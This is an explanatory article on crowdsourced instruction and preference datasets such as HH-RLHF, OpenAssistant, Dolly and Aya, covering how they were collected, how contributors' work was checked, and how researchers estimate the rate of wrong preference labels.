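# Reusing and cleaning crowdsourced instruction and preference datasets for alignment research

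## Instruction and preference datasets built by crowds

Developers make a chat assistant in two broad steps, first training a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then training it further on much smaller datasets that show how an assistant should respond. The second step uses instruction datasets, which pair written requests with good answers, and preference datasets, which pair each request with competing answers and record which one a person liked better.

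Between 2022 and early 2024, several groups collected instruction and preference data from large numbers of people and published it. The contributors were volunteers, employees of the company that wanted the data, crowdworkers paid to do small online tasks, and forum users voting on comments. The data is old for this field, but researchers still use it. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) both report experiments on preference data from this period. How far to trust the data and how much cleaning can improve it depend on how training uses each record and who supplied it.

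### What training does with the data

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate recorded answers by making each answer more probable given its request. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical record from its multilingual collection. A contributor asks in Portuguese for the capital of the state of Bahia. The answer names Salvador, gives 1549 as the year of its founding and adds a sentence on its colonial architecture. The model is trained to reproduce answers like this one, including any errors in them.

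Writing good answers is slow, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons between answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair records one comparison as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example that people wrote by hand for a test set. Someone asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In the first answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests Google. The second answer explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the total number of electors as 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The label marks the first answer as better.

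A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a score that predicts human choice. Developers usually link scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

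Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the assistant's own probabilities can take the place of the scores:

r(A) = β · log(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer A, π₀(A) is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to that copy. (The full expression has one more term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another.) With this substitution, preference learning becomes a single round of ordinary training that makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Alibaba used it for Qwen2, and they consider DPO more sensitive to noisy labels than RLHF.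 Neither formula checks whether the label is right, so if someone swaps chosen and rejected, training pushes the model towards the other answer.

### Why open researchers collected their own

The companies with the best assistants mostly kept their human feedback to themselves. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) complained that such data "often remains proprietary" and that a few well-resourced laboratories therefore did most of the research that depended on it. Meta published its Llama 2 models but not the instruction dataset behind them, so Singh and colleagues could not give its size when they compared instruction datasets. On the Hugging Face page for their own collection of Reddit votes, the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic had also gathered preferences from Reddit but did not make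 them public.

Anthropic did publish other data. Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons with their paper, promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later, and hoped such releases would become standard practice.

Open developers could work around the shortage by producing data automatically. By early 2023 most openly available instruction data came from language models, according to Kilcher and colleagues, who found it limited in complexity, creativity and quality. Volunteers at LAION, the non-profit behind OpenAssistant, had also taken part in an automated effort. *The OIG Dataset* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes about 43 million instructions, nearly all made by automatically reworking existing sources, and presents OpenAssistant as the separate project that would gather human feedback.

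Machine-written answers also created a legal problem. The software company Databricks had trained its first Dolly model on data that a Stanford team had generated with OpenAI's system, and OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to build a competing model. Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, told SiliconANGLE (2023) that the most common question about Dolly was whether people could use it commercially. They could not, so Databricks needed text written by people, and it had several thousand employees who could write it.

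### Who made the data

OpenAssistant is the clearest example of a dataset built by volunteers. More than 13,500 people wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, and rated and ranked one another's messages. The data is organized as conversation trees, each with a prompt at the root, and may include alternative replies beneath it and follow-up messages beneath those. Any path down a tree can serve as an instruction record, and the ranking of replies to the same message yields preference pairs. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees are complete, and 52,159 contain just an opening prompt. Of the 161,443 messages, 8,576 are synthetic.

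Volunteers also wrote the Aya Dataset. Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm, organised the project to cover languages that English-centred datasets neglect, and 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. About 68% of the 204,114 records are new prompts and answers. The rest are edited versions of existing ones, some from older datasets and some from other Aya contributors. The dataset contains only instruction data, with no preference pairs.

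Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, receive no money either, but they get free use of leading models. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of marks because so many different people could hardly apply one grading scale consistently. They had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above three million. The site exists to rank models, and the preference data is a by-product. Outside researchers use the portions that the project releases, as in *PerSPL* (2026), a study of how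 to fit models to individual users' preferences.

Databricks used its own employees as the crowd to make Dolly's successor. A contest among its staff of about 5,000 produced more than 15,000 records. Databricks asked for eight kinds of task, including brainstorming, classification, summarising and open questions. It told contributors not to use generative AI or any web source except Wikipedia, which some tasks needed as a reference text. Ghodsi called it "a reverse Jeopardy" in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Dolly, like Aya, contains only instructions and answers.

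To build HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), Anthropic paid people on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, two online labour marketplaces, to chat with its language models. At every turn, the worker saw two answers and picked one. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, a form of red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* answer. The published pairs list the less harmful answer as "chosen", so in the harmlessness data "chosen" means the answer the worker did not pick. Bai and colleagues largely let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves.

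SHP has no annotators and instead infers preferences from Reddit votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues took questions from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and paired up comments beneath each question. Early comments collect votes just by being visible for longer, so the researchers kept a pair only when the *later* comment had the higher score despite its late start. People wrote both comments, whereas models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF. One weakness of the labels is that Reddit shows voters the current score, and a high score attracts further votes.

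| Dataset | Date | Size | Content | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 169,000 preference pairs | Conversations with Anthropic's models, two answers per pair | Paid crowdworkers |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | Conversation trees with ratings and rankings | Over 13,500 volunteers |
| Dolly | 2023 | Over 15,000 records | English instructions and answers | Databricks employees |
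| SHP | 2023 | 385,563 preference pairs | Reddit questions, each with two comments | Reddit voters |
| Chatbot Arena | From April 2023 | About 240,000 votes by January 2024 | Visitors' prompts, answers from two models, a vote | About 90,000 unpaid site visitors |
| Aya Dataset | 2024 | 204,114 records in 65 languages | Instructions and answers | 2,997 registered volunteers |

Published counts for the same dataset can differ widely. Xiao and colleagues list 169,352 rows for HH-RLHF, while Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations. The second figure is exactly double the first, presumably because Chiang and colleagues count the chosen and rejected versions of each conversation separately.

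A few people can also produce much of a crowdsourced dataset. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers accounted for about 80% of the data. A small group of heavy users wrote a significant share of OpenAssistant, and in Aya one person supplied all the Zulu records and another all the Sindhi ones. One contributor's habits can therefore shape a good part of a dataset, and a cleaning method that assumes errors are randomly distributed may miss their effect.

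Most studies of label errors examine paid crowdworkers. Volunteers had different motives and instructions, so applying error rates from paid work to them is a guess, though often a reasonable one.

### Three defects and their remedies

A record can go wrong in its prompt, its answer or its label.

Singh and colleagues describe an Aya contributor who made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic but never quite understood the format. Each "prompt" was an extract from some text, with no instruction, and each "answer" was the passage that came next. The usual remedy is to remove such records, as Databricks did on a small scale when it deleted Dolly records whose instruction and response were identical. Singh and colleagues suggest that adding a line asking the model to complete the extract would have repaired these prompts, but someone has to write that line and check that it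 fits.

When a prompt is sound but its answer is poor, researchers can keep the prompt and correct or replace the answer. Aya made this part of its collection process by inviting contributors to edit existing records, and the edited answers were 25% longer on average. Longer answers were part of what the organisers had asked for, so the increase shows that editors did substantial work, but not how much the answers improved.

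Preference data can contain wrong labels. Suppose that a crowdworker had judged the pair about the US election and chosen the fluent, inaccurate explanation. This is easy to imagine, because Anthropic's own preference models strongly favoured it, and Bai and colleagues report that their workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Relabelling would swap chosen and rejected but keep both texts, which gains nothing here because neither answer does much to help a reader understand the election. Filtering would discard the pair, including a good question. Only rewriting could supply an answer that explains the election correctly. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button for pairs of this kind.

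Relabelling also requires knowing which label is right, and that depends on what the dataset was meant to record. Anthropic asked its workers for the more helpful *and honest* answer, so a vote for a confident falsehood is an error by the dataset's own standard. Chatbot Arena asks visitors only which answer they prefer, so the same vote could accurately record a visitor's poor judgement. Disagreement between two people doesn't prove that either made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points to annotators who weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy and tone differently, and recommends that datasets publish each annotator's label instead of an average. HH-RLHF records only one person's choice per pair, so researchers can't tell a mistake from a minority opinion using that record alone.

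## How OpenAssistant, Dolly and Aya checked their contributors' work

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAssistant had several volunteers assess each message and published their assessments with the text, so its checks are the easiest to examine. Databricks and the organisers of Aya relied more on contributors revising one another's records.

### One conversation tree

On 5 February 2023, an OpenAssistant volunteer asked for a short introduction to monopsony (a market with only one buyer) that included examples from the labour market. The resulting conversation tree is in the released dataset and is a useful example because parts of it went wrong.

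Writing opening prompts was popular, but answering them was hard work, so the site picked prompts at random from the queue. It also limited how many trees could grow at once (100 in the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, though these changed over time). Most trees in the first release contain only a prompt because that prompt was still waiting to be selected, not because anyone had judged it too poor to answer.

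Three reviewers also had to check a prompt before anyone could answer it. They marked spam and breaches of the guidelines, such as hate speech, personal information or the lack of a clear request, and rated qualities such as creativity and politeness on five-point scales. The monopsony question received an average quality score of 0.92 out of 1. Three volunteers then wrote competing answers, and one of them later took the role of the user and replied to their own answer with "Now explain it to a dog".

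The OpenAssistant site divided the work into single-step tasks so that a volunteer who left after five minutes still contributed something usable. Volunteers completed more than 625,000 of these tasks. The guidelines told anyone replying as the assistant to use verified information, admit uncertainty and keep the answer concise, but the reply page had a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages.

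Each answer needed three reviews. When a prompt had several answers, three volunteers also ranked them, putting accuracy and helpfulness first and ignoring length. They were supposed to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above a false one, so the honest non-answer about US elections ranks above the fluent, inaccurate one. Rankers could also mark all the answers on the page as factually incorrect.

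Further down the monopsony tree, a user asks what regulators could do to protect employees. Two of the three replies answer the question, but the third opens with "Yes, that's correct" and discusses where to keep some program code. Reviewers marked it as failing the task and a third of them called it spam, yet it passed review and went into the release, though the rankers put it last. Another user asks for historical examples of monopsony and gets a single reply, about the descendants of the painter Bouguereau. There was no other reply to rank it against, so only its labels, including an average quality score of 0.125, indicate a problem. The same volunteer wrote both off-topic replies, which look like text pasted into the wrong window.

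If someone turns every path through this tree into an instruction record, they will train a model on both replies. The reviewers had spotted the problem, but both replies met the rule for accepting messages. A later user can therefore remove them by applying a stricter rule to the reviewers' labels. Stanley (2023), a developer on the project, listed these labels as part of the release when he announced it.

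### Points and the Trollboard

Volunteers earned points for finished tasks, with more for answering as the assistant than for writing a prompt. Many of the points depended on how other people later judged the work. Volunteers gained points when others ranked their answers highly, and could lose points if others called the answers spam or voted them down. Daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards showed the totals.

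Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes against them. There were few moderators for the many users, so they used the Trollboard to decide whose work to read first. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written. The software also had a setting to delete any reply with more than four red flags.

This system was well suited to finding vandals but less suited to finding diligent volunteers who wrote pleasant, inaccurate answers, because those volunteers could climb the ordinary leaderboard without appearing near the top of the Trollboard.

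### Merging rankings that disagree

OpenAssistant merged different people's rankings of the same answers using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule also known as ranked pairs. The method compares the answers in pairs and sorts the pairs by how many people preferred the winner. It then accepts the results in order, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted.

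Kilcher and colleagues give a simple example in which two volunteers rank three answers A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three place A and B above C, so those results go into the merged order first. A beats B by two votes to one, which is consistent with those results, so the final order is A, B, C.

The skipping rule matters when majority preferences form a cycle. For example, three volunteers might rank the answers A, B, C, while two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B.

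| Contest | Votes for the winner | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 5 | 2 |
| B beats C | 5 | 2 |
| C beats A | 4 | 3 |

The two 5–2 results place A above B and B above C. Four volunteers preferred C to A, which gave C the win, but including that result would create a cycle. The method therefore drops it and returns the ranking A, B, C.

OpenAssistant was set to collect only three rankings. With three complete rankings of three answers, the majority preferences can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) only if every pairwise vote is 2–1. No result is then weaker than the others, so an arbitrary tie-break settles the order. The released messages include the merged rank but not the votes behind it, so a unanimous preference looks the same as a narrow one. The quality labels preserve slightly more information, because each comes with an average and a count of reviewers. For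 a yes-or-no label such as spam, those two numbers are enough to work out how many reviewers voted each way.

### What moderation removed

To test their moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. They left out unfinished conversation trees because moderators might still delete messages from them.

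| Average Detoxify score | 3,422 deleted messages | 71,359 retained messages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.63% | 0.99% |
| Insult | 2.09% | 0.72% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.18% |
| Identity attack | 0.65% | 0.12% |

Deleted messages scored several times higher in every category, which Kilcher and colleagues take as evidence that moderation worked. This is decent evidence for toxicity, but even the deleted messages had low scores on average, so toxicity can't have been the reason for most deletions. Volunteers and moderators also removed text for factual errors and bad grammar, and deleting a message also deleted every reply beneath it, good or bad. The comparison doesn't show how many wrong answers remained in the dataset.

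### Who the volunteers were

Kilcher and colleagues warn that the most active users' values may be over-represented in the ratings as well as the text. They surveyed contributors through the project's Discord chat server and received 270 replies. Of the respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. About 40% had never contributed to a community project before. 59% agreed that the messages they had rated or ranked were "really high quality", and 11% disagreed.

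The respondents were about 2% of the volunteers, all of them people who used Discord, saw the announcement and chose to answer. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that this favours active contributors. The survey therefore can't establish the age or sex of the whole group, and the finding that over 95% were glad to have taken part is weak evidence about people who tried the site once and left. The survey also counts each respondent once, however much that person wrote. Even a survey of every volunteer would need to weight the answers by output to describe who wrote the text.

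### Text pasted from ChatGPT

OpenAssistant began collecting messages in January 2023, when ChatGPT was new and popular, and its points system gave volunteers a reason to produce answers quickly. The guidelines banned pasting from other sources and named ChatGPT in particular. Moderators banned users they caught doing this and deleted their contributions. The developers also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and hoped down-votes would catch generic answers.

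A phrase search catches careless copying, but it misses chatbot answers from which a volunteer has deleted the telltale sentence, and reviewers may approve a chatbot answer if it is fluent. Kilcher and colleagues concede that their measures "cannot remove all ChatGPT-generated content" and that later users may need to filter again. They don't estimate how much remains. Anyone can remove the messages that the dataset marks as synthetic by checking one field, but the unmarked text is a problem for researchers who want a record of human writing and for anyone worried about OpenAI's terms of use.

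### The first models

In an early draft of the paper, people compared answers from a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on OpenAssistant data with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Leaving ties aside, the OpenAssistant model won 48.3% of 5,889 comparisons. The benchmark scores in a later version of the paper were much less favorable. On HumanEval, a programming test, an OpenAssistant Pythia model of the same size scored 0.10, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.72. People choosing between two chat answers may never ask for the things a weaker model can't do.

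Kilcher and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that their models consistently beat the originals. A Falcon model's average score on seven standard tests rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on top-ranked conversations, while the Pythia model's average fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28.

The rankings were supposed to improve models further through RLHF. Kilcher and colleagues compared two versions of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one with instruction tuning only and one that also had reinforcement learning from an OpenAssistant reward model.

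| Test | Instruction tuning | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from an LLM judge (a language model that compares answers) | 979 | 1068 |
| Average of standard tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | 0.20 | 0.15 |

OpenAI reported larger and more uniform gains from RLHF with InstructGPT than OpenAssistant did. Kilcher and colleagues suggest that this could be partly because OpenAI's labellers ranked answers written by its own model, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people. A reward model trained only on comparisons of human answers may have had no examples of the mistakes that the assistant makes, such as repeating itself or fluently citing invented sources.

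The explanation is plausible, but Kilcher and colleagues did not test it against others, such as noise in the rankings. They had used human-written answers largely because they were already ranking those answers for quality control. They planned to collect rankings of their own model's answers next. If the explanation is right, SHP should have a similar weakness, because it also compares only human writing.

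### The second release and the end of the project

OpenAssistant's first release covers messages up to 12 April 2023, and its *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* extends the collection to 5 November. The number of finished trees in the main download rose from 10,364 to 13,854, and the total number of messages grew by about 47,000 to 208,584. Volunteers produced roughly 13,000 messages a week up to the first release and about 1,600 a week between the two releases.

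The second release also has a separate file of 19,296 messages, about 9% of the total, that moderators deleted or reviewers rejected. Many were removed for poor quality, but OpenAssistant lists wrong language tags as another frequent reason. Correcting those tags could recover some good text.

OpenAssistant describes its main download as free of spam and deleted messages, but the accompanying statistics list 4,376 of its 135,174 messages as deleted and only 129,517 as accepted, so users should check the review fields themselves.

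*OpenAssistant is Completed*, by the software developer Willison, summarises a video of 24 October 2023 in which Yannic Kilcher announced the end of the project. Kilcher pointed to other teams' use of the data as a success, but said that the project could no longer justify the work of running the infrastructure and the moderation teams. Although the contributors were unpaid, the dataset still took a lot of work to run, and checking contributions was a large part of that work. LAION has since posted a notice that the project has concluded.

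### Dolly

Databricks had fewer unknown contributors to check because it used its own staff. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the process encouraged people to "tweak" their colleagues' examples. Later, employees could answer colleagues' questions. According to Search Engine Journal, Databricks asked them to rephrase the question first and to choose only questions they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly.

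Rephrasing is a light check on a prompt, because a request that makes no sense is hard to reword. It doesn't check the new answer, which still needs another reader. Dolly's released records also lack reviewers' ratings, so later users can't sort them by rating as they can OpenAssistant's. To keep out machine-written text, Databricks seems to have relied mainly on its rule against using generative AI. Employees had less reason than anonymous volunteers to break that rule, but they were competing in a contest, which rewards speed, and nobody has shown how well they followed it.

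Others soon found errors in Databricks' Dolly dataset, which the company had suggested might be better than the one behind ChatGPT. Cleanlab's *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* describes using the company's software to find many Dolly answers that were inaccurate given the reference text supplied with the question. These errors are notable because the contributors had the relevant passage in front of them. A Hugging Face post by cmauck10, *How to find issues in dolly-15k to improve LLM training*, also reports vague instructions, poor writing, toxic language and personal information. Both pages promote a way of finding bad data, so they are good evidence that such errors exist but not of how common they are.

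The data-annotation company Argilla corrected Dolly records by hand. For its *databricks-dolly-15k-curated-en* dataset, annotators had to supply a final version of each instruction, reference text and answer, copying the original if it was already sound. Treating these fields separately is useful because a Dolly answer can contradict its reference text, and the annotator must then decide which of the two to change. An overall quality score doesn't show which one is wrong.

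Ghodsi also acknowledged that the contributors, though spread across 40 countries, all worked for one software company and did not represent the world's population. Proofreading cannot fix this limitation, but he argued that the data could still suit the business uses Databricks had in mind.

### Aya

Aya's volunteers could edit one another's work, and edited records make up about a third of the dataset. OpenAssistant had no editing task, so a reviewer who found a wrong date in an otherwise correct answer could rate the answer lower or write a competing one, but couldn't correct the date.

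Editing also let the organisers reuse older data in languages where they had little else. Fluent speakers can easily spot many flaws in such data that are hard for software to detect, such as a stilted phrase or an answer that only makes sense in English. They can then fix these flaws without having to think of a new question.

Peer correction needs a second fluent speaker, though. Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each, so nobody else corrected the work in either. The organisers would also have found these languages the hardest to check themselves. Peer correction evidently had limits in larger groups too, since the contributor who submitted thousands of bare extracts did so partly in English. Somebody needed to notice the pattern across that person's submissions and explain the task again, and editing records one by one is a slow way to find such a pattern. OpenAssistant's moderators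 at least had a page that grouped complaints by user.

### Which defects each design could catch

| Defect | OpenAssistant | Dolly | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no clear request | Three reviewers could reject it before anyone answered | A colleague might reword it while answering | Another volunteer could rewrite it |
| Poor or incorrect answer | Reviewers could mark it down and rankers could place it last | A colleague might tweak it | Another volunteer could correct it |
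| Mistaken preference | Other rankers could outvote it | No preference data | No preference data |
| One person's repeated error | The Trollboard exposed it if others complained | Peer tweaks might catch single cases | Edits might catch single cases, given another speaker |

OpenAssistant had the best protection against spam and abuse, and only its labels let later users apply a stricter standard. Aya's design could save a good question that came with a flawed answer, while OpenAssistant's reviewers could only penalise such a contribution. Databricks could trust Dolly's contributors more, but it gave later users the least information for filtering the data.

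A confident answer with one wrong fact could pass the checks in all three projects, because catching the error takes a reviewer who knows the subject or looks it up. OpenAssistant told reviewers to research the facts and to skip an answer if they couldn't determine whether it was right, but its labels don't record whether a reviewer did this research or simply liked the answer.

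## How many preference labels are wrong

HH-RLHF records only one crowdworker's choice per pair, so estimating its noise rate (the share of labels that are wrong) requires comparing the labels with something else. Researchers have used their own judgement, other annotators and several kinds of model. Their figures range from about 25% to 39%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### How Anthropic collected the labels

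Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its answers. They therefore did quick spot-checks of workers' writing rather than selecting workers by label quality. They looked most closely at the most productive Mechanical Turk workers, kept those whose dialogues were varied and sophisticated, and banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be about as useful for the effort involved as a smaller one checked more carefully.

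Workers marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and Bai and colleagues removed some close calls by dropping every comparison with the weakest available preference. They gave the remaining pairs equal weight and recorded no ties.

The answers also changed as the project went on. Workers first compared answers from an early model, producing about 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later comparisons used answers from stronger models and were almost entirely about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both answers scored highly, so the later pairs may have been harder for people to judge too.

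After collecting the data, Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 pairs from the test set themselves. They agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers.

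Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 pairs were unusually hard, because their preference models were several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. But the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on crowdworkers' labels. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from inconsistent choices, which tend to average out over many examples. If the disagreement had come only from a taste the workers shared, the model should have learned that taste.

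Turning 63% into a noise rate takes further assumptions about how people make mistakes.

### Reading the pairs again

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) combined models with human readers in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* They first scored every pair with eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, a public test of such models, then grouped the pairs by how many of the eight scored the chosen answer higher.

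| Models that agreed with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.02% | 6.78% | 7.11% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.94% | 14.23% | 18.66% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.74% | 36.59% | 37.16% |
| All 8 | 22.29% | 42.40% | 37.07% |

The first two rows add up to about 26% of the dataset, which gives the paper's headline figure of "over 25%". The reward models that Yeh and colleagues call "gold" are not a neutral standard, because at least one had HH-RLHF in its training data, which would tend to make it agree with the labels.

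For the second stage, they drew 40 pairs from each group, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Three annotators from their own lab read all 160 pairs and explained their decisions. Like Anthropic's workers, the annotators got no strict definition of "better", but could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

The majority of annotators preferred the rejected answer in 25% of the pairs and called both answers bad in another 25%. Fewer than 5% of the pairs had no majority. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

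These percentages do not apply to the whole dataset. Pairs whose label no model supported make up a quarter of the sample but only 7% of HH-RLHF, so the sample contains far more doubtful labels than a random one would.

### Six sources of unreliability

Yeh and colleagues then examined three kinds of problem pair and sorted the causes into six types.

| Source | No model agreed with the label, and most annotators opposed it | Most annotators called both answers bad | Annotators disagreed with one another |
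|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One of Yeh and colleagues' examples of mislabelling comes from a conversation about dating. The user says that board games are a great idea and asks for "any others". In the chosen answer, the assistant claims expertise in board games and offers to design a custom one. In the rejected answer, it suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike or cooking together. They acknowledge that the user might have wanted more board games, but the chosen answer doesn't name any, so it doesn't meet the request on either reading.

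In another conversation, someone wants a program that reads books aloud and mentions that most of the books are in epub format. The chosen answer asks about budget and format, although the user has just given the format. The rejected answer names two products, then breaks off mid-sentence. Yeh and colleagues classify this as a difference in criteria, since one reader may be willing to wait for a precise recommendation while another wants a quick one. Because both answers have faults, swapping the label would not obviously improve this record.

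Annotators have different thresholds for how good an answer has to be. For example, a user asks how to meet people in a new city. One response offers to connect the user with a service, and the other talks about sociology. A demanding annotator calls both useless, while a lenient one thinks the first is slightly better.

The 2% mislabelling figure covers only pairs on which the three annotators disagreed. These pairs should contain few plain mistakes, because readers agree about plain mistakes. The 64% figure is biased in the opposite direction, because Yeh and colleagues selected pairs where the models and most of the annotators disagreed with the label.

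"Both are bad" was especially common in the harmlessness data, where workers tried to make the model misbehave. In one pair, a user plans to rob a neighbour and both answers help. The label correctly records which answer the worker considered less harmful, but training on it still makes a harmful answer more likely.

### An earlier estimate from reward gaps

Wang and colleagues had found a similar figure before Yeh and colleagues, using a different method. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, shuffling the order of the data each time. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference across the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the label.

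When a user asks for a singer's home address, the chosen answer refuses, the rejected one supplies an address, and the average gap is large, at 9.16. When a user asks for a running routine, both answers just ask what the user has in mind, and the gap is 0.0027. Wang and colleagues call labels with gaps this small ambiguous and treat those with clearly negative gaps as probably incorrect.

They tested the measure by asking GPT-4 to label a validation set, which they sorted by gap and divided into groups of 500.

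| Group of 500 pairs | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest gaps | 16.4% |
| Gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest gaps | 95.6% |

This is good evidence that the gap can rank labels from doubtful to reliable, but much weaker evidence that every negative gap marks an error. For gaps near zero, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels barely more often than chance, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge. Yeh and colleagues cite work in which, when two answers differed only slightly, GPT-4 chose each about half the time over repeated trials.

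Some negative gaps would appear even if every worker had chosen with care. Under the Bradley–Terry model, workers would still choose the lower-scoring answer about 27% of the time when the scores differ by one point. The gaps are also biased in the other direction, because the ten models were trained on the labels they were later used to check, and a model that memorises a wrong label will give it a positive gap.

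### The Cleanlab figures

The highest and most recent estimate comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran the error-finding software Cleanlab on five datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
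| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF appears to have eleven times as many bad labels as HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored individual answers for helpfulness, but the sample count for HH-RLHF is odd. Pan and colleagues give 321,600 samples, exactly double the 160,800 pairs in the training sets that *CLHA* (2024) lists (42,537, 43,835, 22,007 and 52,421).

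The likely explanation is that they split each pair into two samples, labelling one answer good and the other bad. This fits their paper's definition of a sample as one prompt with one response. But it is an inference, because their implementation appendix mentions Cleanlab without explaining how they labelled HH-RLHF or which classifier supplied the predictions.

Splitting pairs could greatly inflate the estimate because of how Cleanlab works. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method:

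1. Train a classifier on part of the data and use it to predict labels for the rest, so that it never judges an item it has trained on.
2. For each class, average the probability that the classifier gives to that class over all the items labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as a probable error if its predicted probability for a *different* class reaches that class's threshold.

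The method assumes that every item has one true label. That works for labeling whether a photograph shows a leopard, but "chosen" only means that a worker preferred one answer to the other in the pair. If both answers are good, the rejected one still gets the label "bad". An accurate classifier will predict "good", and Cleanlab will count an error although the worker made no mistake. The same happens when both answers are bad, because the chosen one gets the label "good".

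A weak classifier inflates the estimated noise rate further. Suppose it can hardly tell chosen answers from rejected ones, and gives chosen answers an average probability of 0.51 of being good and rejected answers an average of 0.49. The threshold for "good" is then 0.51. If the predictions are spread evenly around their averages, nearly half of the rejected answers will reach that threshold, and nearly half of the chosen answers will reach the threshold for "bad". Cleanlab would then report a noise rate approaching 50%, however careful the workers had been.

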